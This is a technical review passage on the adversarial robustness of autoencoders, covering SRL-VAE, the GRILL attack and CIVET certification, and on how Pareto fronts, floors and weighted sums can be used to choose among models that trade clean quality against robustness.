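Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* that the same training improved both reconstruction quality and robustness. They started with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and fine-tuned its encoder for 5,000 steps on 100,000 images. They left the decoder unchanged so that the resulting model, SRL-VAE, would still work with the existing generator.

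At each step, an attack changes every colour value by up to 8/255 to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The encoder then learns to produce a code from which the decoder can reconstruct the original image. A second loss term, the originality loss, penalises the encoder if its codes for unaltered images differ from the original encoder's.

The table gives results for unaltered images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of squared error, and SSIM compares local structure; higher values are better for both. LPIPS is a learned measure of visual difference, and lower values are better for LPIPS and FID.

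| Autoencoder | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.68 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| SRL-VAE | 24.46 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| SRL-VAE without originality loss | 26.55 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 15.46 |

SRL-VAE improved on the original in three of the four measures. Its squared error was about 16 percent lower, but its LPIPS was slightly worse. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, its squared error was about 20 percent lower, and its LPIPS was again slightly worse.

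The version without the originality loss had the lowest squared error of the three, but its LPIPS and FID were much worse. A model can get this result by producing blurred averages, which keep the squared error low but look less real. Ohayon and colleagues found a similar conflict between realism and robustness in image restoration. The originality loss prevents most of this damage, but it also reduces robustness. On images altered by the PhotoGuard attack, dividing the weight of this loss by ten lowered the FID of reconstructions from 28.5 to 19.9, and multiplying it by ten raised the FID to 75.8.

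The improvement on clean images may not come from the adversarial training. The original autoencoder's training also included a loss from a second network that scored realism, while the fine-tuning used only squared error and LPIPS. Extra training on squared error alone could raise PSNR. The main tables don't include an encoder fine-tuned in the same way on unaltered images, a comparison that would have separated the two effects. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its results. Its method made an autoencoder more tolerant of errors in generated codes, and reconstruction improved slightly, but the paper attributes that improvement to different training settings and predicts slightly worse reconstruction with identical settings.

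Lee and colleagues also trained an image generator on the new codes. Its FID was 91.27, compared with 91.54 with the original autoencoder. The generator trained for only ten passes through the data and both scores are poor, so this shows only that the new encoder did no obvious harm.

To test robustness, Lee and colleagues used PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, tools that add faint perturbations to pictures to stop image generators from editing or imitating them. They edited 100 protected photographs and compared the results with edits of the unprotected originals. A lower FID means that the protection had less effect:

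| Protection | FID, original autoencoder | FID, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

SRL-VAE also resisted Nightshade, which corrupts a generator by adding altered images to its training data. However, an autoencoder that resists PhotoGuard removes PhotoGuard's protection from people who don't want others to edit their pictures.

Lee and colleagues don't say in the main text whether they recalculated the perturbations to attack the new encoder. If they used perturbations designed for the original encoder, the results show that old attacks work less well, but an attacker who knows about SRL-VAE could design new ones. The decoder is also unchanged and just as steep as before, so any perturbation that still moves the code far enough will do as much damage as it did in the original model.

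Image compression offers a similar choice of defences. According to the survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), adversarial training increases development costs but can protect a learned compressor better than defences added after training, which are less predictable. Some compressors also become more sensitive when designers improve the model that predicts each symbol of the code from earlier ones, because an error in one symbol can then affect many others. Simplifying the dependencies between symbols can improve robustness.

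### What stronger attacks reveal

Defences can look effective because they make attacks harder to optimise. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested this with their attack, GRILL, which restores lost gradient signals. It measures how far the perturbation moves the output of each intermediate layer, adds these distances and multiplies the sum by the change in the reconstruction.

They attacked five autoencoders with a single perturbation for all images, first undefended and then with a defence that moves each code towards a more likely region before decoding. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the strongest earlier attack in the comparison.

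| Autoencoder | Without a defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE, with many layers of codes | 38 to 57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE, with a diffusion model as decoder | 14 to 16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE, which separates the coordinates of the code | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | about the same | up to 78% |
| MAE, which fills in hidden parts of an image | about the same | no gain |

The β-VAE result is the most relevant to claims about new defences. The undefended model had no weakness that earlier attacks had missed, but with the defence added, the earlier attack missed much of the damage that was still possible. A test with that attack alone would therefore have overstated the protection. For NVAE and DiffAE, the researchers compared GRILL only with attacks on the code, because decoding took too much computation. GRILL might have had a smaller advantage on those two models over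 an attack on the output.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues didn't test Lipschitz-VAEs, CIVET or SRL-VAE, but the errors certified by Xu and colleagues limit what a better attack could achieve against some of these models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a better attack could raise the average error from 0.0124 to at most 0.0153 for the CIVET model, and from 0.0173 to at most 0.0760 for the adversarially trained VAE. SRL-VAE has no certified error, so there is no comparable limit for it.

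## How should a model be chosen when robustness is one goal among several?

A designer should first discard any model that another beats on every goal, and then choose among the rest with a rule that suits the intended use. The final choice depends on how much clean quality the user would give up for robustness, so measurements alone can't settle it. In a 2025 presentation, Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advised organisations to accept such trade-offs and set priorities according to the system and its use.

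### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose every model has two scores, clean error and worst-case error, and lower is better for both. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. A user who cares only about these two errors has no reason to choose a dominated model. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front.

This is the definition in TU Delft's lecture slides *Multi-objective optimization*. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), a paper on training robust classifiers, uses a looser one, in which a solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves every objective at once. The two definitions differ when models tie on an objective. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, Xu and colleagues measured a clean error of 0.0041 for both the undefended VAE and the adversarially trained one, but certified errors of 0.0340 and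 0.0167, respectively. The adversarially trained model dominates under the stricter definition. Under the looser one, the undefended model is still Pareto optimal because no other model has a lower clean error.

Dominance is harder to establish when the designer knows only a range for the worst-case error. One model certainly dominates another if its certified error is lower than the error an attack has already caused in the other, and its clean error is no higher. CIVET, the certified training method, meets this test against the Lipschitz-VAE on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, where the ranges overlap.

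A front measured on one network may not hold for another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied how often training used unaltered images. For a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, raising the weight on these images from 1 to 2 improved accuracy at all five attack budgets tested, including zero (no attack). For the larger WideResNet-28-10, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.19 to 94.56 percent but lowered accuracy at all the other budgets.

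### Three rules of choice

With a **robustness floor**, the designer sets a limit on worst-case error and picks the model with the lowest clean error among those within the limit. This suits uses where an error above the limit is unacceptable, however rare.

A designer can set a quality floor, the largest acceptable error on clean inputs, and pick the model with the lowest worst-case error among those that meet it. This suits products whose users see every reconstruction and where attacks are rare or do limited harm.

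A quality floor is often set as a maximum loss relative to an undefended model, so the choice of that model matters. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the clean accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers was on average 17.88 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, but only 9.48 points below the ordinary median. If the permitted loss were 10 points, a robust classifier with average accuracy would therefore fail when compared with the best ordinary classifier but pass when compared with the median.

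**Weighted sum.** The designer picks the model that minimises

(1 − w) × clean error + w × worst-case error

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. This suits users who can say how much clean error they would accept to remove a unit of worst-case error. If attackers alter a share w of the inputs in the most damaging way, and all errors are equally costly, the sum is simply the average error.

If the designer sets minimum requirements, every candidate may fail them, which shows that no available model is good enough. Choosing by a weighted sum of scores would not reveal this, because it always selects a model, even one with an intolerable worst-case error.

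A designer can also set floors on accuracy and robustness, then optimize another goal such as size. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *ORBITAL*, shrink neural networks that classify imagined movements from brain signals. They choose the network with the fewest parameters whose clean accuracy is no more than 3 percentage points below the full network's and whose accuracy under a quick attack is no more than 2 points below. They also keep a list of networks that no other dominates on accuracy, robustness and size together. Counting size as a criterion keeps more networks on this list. One network with 39 percent fewer parameters is there only because it is smaller, since it was less accurate than the full network both with and without attacks.

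### Why a weighted sum can miss a model

Suppose three models have clean and worst-case errors of (1, 9), (6, 6) and (9, 1). None dominates another. The second model's weighted average error is 6 for any weight, while at least one of the others always averages 5 or less. Minimizing the weighted average therefore never selects the second model, although it is the only one with both errors below 7.

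On a graph, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum moves this line towards the origin until it touches the last available model. If part of the front curves inward, away from the origin, the line passes the models inside the dent before it reaches a model at one of the dent's edges, so no choice of weights selects the models inside. In lecture notes for an MIT course, de Weck and Willcox describe this problem and add that evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced solutions, so trying many weights may return the same few models.

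The brain-signal networks provide a real case. These are the results from the stronger attacks that Rehman and Shafique used for confirmation:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 57.39% | 21.27% | 0% |
| Slightly reduced | 55.32% | 22.22% | 13.24% |
| Further reduced | 53.95% | 23.06% | 26.27% |

The two floors select the slightly reduced network, but no weighted sum would, even one that includes size. Averaging the values for the full network (40 percent) and the further reduced one (60 percent) gives 55.33, 22.34 and 15.76, which is better than the slightly reduced network on all three measures. So for any set of weights in the sum, at least one of the other two networks has a better total.

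This difference also affects training. A Lipschitz constraint works like a robustness floor, because the designer fixes the Lipschitz constant and training finds the best reconstructions within that constraint. CIVET instead minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and its error limit. A sweep over Lipschitz constants could therefore find models in an inward-curving part of the front that a sweep over loss weights would miss, if training finds the best model at each setting.

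### A choice between two MNIST models

Among the fully connected MNIST models of Xu and colleagues, the choice between the Lipschitz-VAE and CIVET is close at a budget of 0.3 per pixel. The Lipschitz-VAE had a clean error of 0.0064 and a certified error of 0.0486, while CIVET had a clean error of 0.0043 and a certified error of 0.0507. Each model leads by 0.0021 on one measure, so neither is better on both.

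If certified error must be at most 0.050, only the Lipschitz-VAE qualifies. At a limit of 0.052, both models qualify, and CIVET is the better choice because its clean error is lower. At 0.045, neither does. If clean error must instead be at most 0.005, only CIVET qualifies.

A weighted sum of clean and certified error favors the Lipschitz-VAE only if certified error gets more than half the weight. Few applications would face attacks on more than half their inputs. If attackers altered 5 percent of inputs, an error under attack would have to be more than 19 times as harmful as an equal error on a clean image to justify choosing the Lipschitz-VAE.

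The break-even weight of one half also depends on the units. CIVET's certified error is 4 percent higher than the Lipschitz-VAE's, but the Lipschitz-VAE's clean error is 49 percent higher than CIVET's. If the designer compares proportional differences, dividing each error by the lower of the two models' values before adding, the Lipschitz-VAE scores better only if certified error gets more than 92 percent of the weight. The designer should therefore choose the units before the weight.

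The ranking also changes with the measure of robustness:

| Measure of robustness | Lipschitz-VAE | CIVET | Weight above which the Lipschitz-VAE wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified error | 0.0486 | 0.0507 | 50% |
| Latent space attack | 0.0366 | 0.0412 | 31% |
| Maximum damage attack | 0.0409 | 0.0359 | None |
| Higher of the two attack errors | 0.0409 | 0.0412 | 88% |

CIVET is better on both measures under the maximum damage attack, but the Lipschitz-VAE is clearly more robust under the latent space attack. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, and when each model faces the attack that damages it more, their errors differ by only 0.0003. The published results don't show how much these errors vary between training runs, so this difference is too small to decide between the models. CIVET's lower clean error is a better basis for the choice.

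Some users can avoid this choice by using a third model. Xu and colleagues also trained a CIVET model with convolutional layers, which had a clean error of 0.0031 and a certified error of 0.0274. It performed better than both fully connected models on these measures and under both attacks. However, its code has 32 numbers instead of ten, so it isn't a substitute when the code must be short.

### Other goals that the constant affects

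A Lipschitz-VAE's scattered codes can make samples from the prior poor, and reconstruction error doesn't measure sample quality. A designer who needs a generator should score samples separately, and measure performance on every goal again after any change to the KL weight.

For applications that use the code without running the decoder, the encoder's constant b matters, not the product ab. How small b must be depends on how far apart the codes of different inputs are, so the designer should measure how well the application performs on codes from altered inputs.

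Robustness on one task is a poor guide to other goals. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compared training methods for classifiers that can decline to answer when they are unsure. One method had an average accuracy of 69.90 percent, compared with 68.05 percent for standard adversarial training. But its uncertainty estimates were slightly worse at identifying likely mistakes, with an error score of 8.00 compared with 7.85.

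The fully connected MNIST models took 24 minutes to train as Lipschitz-VAEs and 41 minutes with CIVET. Training Lipschitz-VAEs with six different Lipschitz constants, three runs each, would take about seven hours. Barrett and colleagues trained all their models on a 2017 laptop. A Lipschitz-VAE's certificate also covers every attack budget and tolerance, while CIVET trains for a chosen budget.

Among models that are good enough, a designer can choose the one that needs the fewest resources. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) applies this approach to 11 machine learning models, selecting those that reach each target accuracy in the fewest training steps. Models that did best on this measure in training were likely to do so in validation too.

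Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training can make a model robust without proving that it is, while formal verification can prove robustness but doesn't improve it. Lipschitz-bounded networks both improve robustness and provide a proof of it. A user who needs a proof should base the minimum robustness requirement on the certified error or margin, but test results are enough for a user who only needs protection from known attacks.

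A low Lipschitz constant can be less helpful when a system combines several models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that lowering this constant in classifiers made each classifier more robust, but also made an attack on one more likely to work on the others. The proposed remedy, LOTOS, trains corresponding layers of different models to be most sensitive to different directions.

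### Matching the choice to the use

In compression, the code length determines how much data the sender has to transmit or store, so the designer should compare models with codes of equal length. A quality floor suits this use because every user sees the clean error, while only some face an attack. Among the models that meet the floor, the designer can choose the one with the lowest worst-case error.

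**Anomaly detection** needs a different measure of quality. A detector flags inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so a model that also reconstructs anomalies well will miss them. The designer should measure how many anomalies the detector catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, with and without an attack.

A Lipschitz constant limits how much an attacker can lower an anomaly's score. Suppose the autoencoder decodes the mean of the code, and the detector flags any image more than 4 away from its reconstruction. An anomaly 6 away escapes only if the attacker reduces that distance by at least 2. If the whole autoencoder has constant L, this takes a perturbation of length at least 2/(1 + L). For a Lipschitz-VAE with M = 5, L is at most 6.25 once the final sigmoid is counted correctly, so the perturbation must be at least about 0.28 long. A smaller L increases this minimum length but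 may raise the error on normal inputs and cause more false alarms.

When an autoencoder cleans images before they reach a classifier, the classifier's label is the result that matters. The designer should compare the classifier's accuracy on reconstructions of clean and attacked images. The attack should target the autoencoder and classifier together.

The classifier also determines the tolerance r. Suppose its label is certified not to change when a reconstruction moves by up to 1.5. The VAE then needs r = 1.5, far less than the 8 in the main MNIST comparison. At M = 5, with ε = 0.5, encoder noise of 0.1 and the sigmoid's exact constant, this smaller r lowers the certified margin from 1.14 to 0.16. If the classifier must be right nearly every time, ε must also be higher.

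**Wireless channel estimation** suits a robustness floor, because a poor estimate reduces the efficiency of the connection. Xu and colleagues give these signal-to-noise ratios for the FIRE system at a budget of 25 percent of average signal amplitude:

| Training | No attack | Under RAFA | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.79 dB | 10.16 dB | −2.35 dB |
| Adversarial training | 17.40 dB | 14.09 dB | 3.17 dB |
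| CIVET | 15.82 dB | 15.43 dB | 13.88 dB |

Adversarial training and CIVET both qualify if the operator requires 12 decibels under RAFA, the tested radio attack. Adversarial training is the better choice in that case because it scores 1.58 decibels higher without an attack. If the operator requires a certified 12 decibels, only CIVET qualifies.

A worst-case robustness requirement is stricter than necessary when disturbances are random rather than chosen by an attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains classifiers to resist most, rather than all, perturbations up to a given size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed inputs stayed within 1 percentage point of that achieved by ordinary training. The method doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the rare perturbations that still cause errors.

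### Errors in selection

The same FIRE experiments show how a weak attack can mislead a designer. Under RAFA, the undefended model's ratio was 5.35 decibels at a budget of 15 percent, 14.32 at 20 percent and 10.16 at 25 percent. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true worst case can't improve as the budget grows. Unless the table contains an error, the attacks at 20 and 25 percent failed to find perturbations that were much more harmful than the ones they used. A designer who tested only at 20 percent and required 14 decibels would choose the undefended model.

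Judging robustness by only one kind of attack is also risky. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained convolutional VAE had an error of 0.0154 under the latent space attack, slightly lower than CIVET's 0.0163. Under the maximum damage attack, the VAE's error was 0.0386 and CIVET's was 0.0261. The VAE's certified error was also higher, at 0.0972 compared with 0.0274 for CIVET.

Rehman and Shafique limit this risk without running computationally intensive attacks on every candidate. They screen all the networks with one quick attack, then test the selected ones with four stronger attacks. An input counts as a success only if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and under each of the four. For an autoencoder, the equivalent is to record the highest error any attack causes on each image, then average these errors across images. Averaging the errors for each attack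 separately and taking the higher average, as in the MNIST example above, can understate the damage when different images are vulnerable to different attacks.

Small leads can also be due to chance. The further reduced brain-signal network was 1.79 percentage points more accurate under attack than the full one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The more candidates a designer compares, the more likely the apparent winner was lucky, so the designer should retest it on new data.

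Even a robustness certificate needs checking. In one demonstration from the software audit that Brau and colleagues describe, the program overstated the share of MNIST test images on which a model was robust, reporting 98.42 percent.

Certified margins depend on r and ε, so they should be compared at the same values of both. Using the published formula with ε = 0.5 and r = 8, a Lipschitz-VAE with M = 5 has a margin of 0.22, twice the 0.11 of one with M = 7. At r = 3, the M = 5 model's margin is only 0.07, so comparing it with the M = 7 model's margin at r = 8 would make the M = 7 model look more robust.

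Euclidean and per-pixel certificates cover different perturbations, so a designer comparing two models has to test both with the same norm, preferably the one that best describes the expected attack.

CIVET's certified error includes the distance between a reconstruction and the original image, but a robustness margin does not. With a clean error of 0.0064 per pixel, an MNIST reconstruction is 2.2 away from its original. If an attack then moves it by the permitted 8, the distance may reach 10.2. This is an error of 0.13 per pixel, more than twice either certified error in the MNIST example.

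A stable reconstruction can still be a bad one. A decoder that always returns a grey square has an unlimited margin, so if the designer plots margin against clean error, only another model with an unlimited margin can dominate it. The designer can exclude this decoder by setting a minimum reconstruction quality. Replacing the margin with worst-case error against the original image also excludes it, provided that another model has both a lower clean error and a lower worst-case error.
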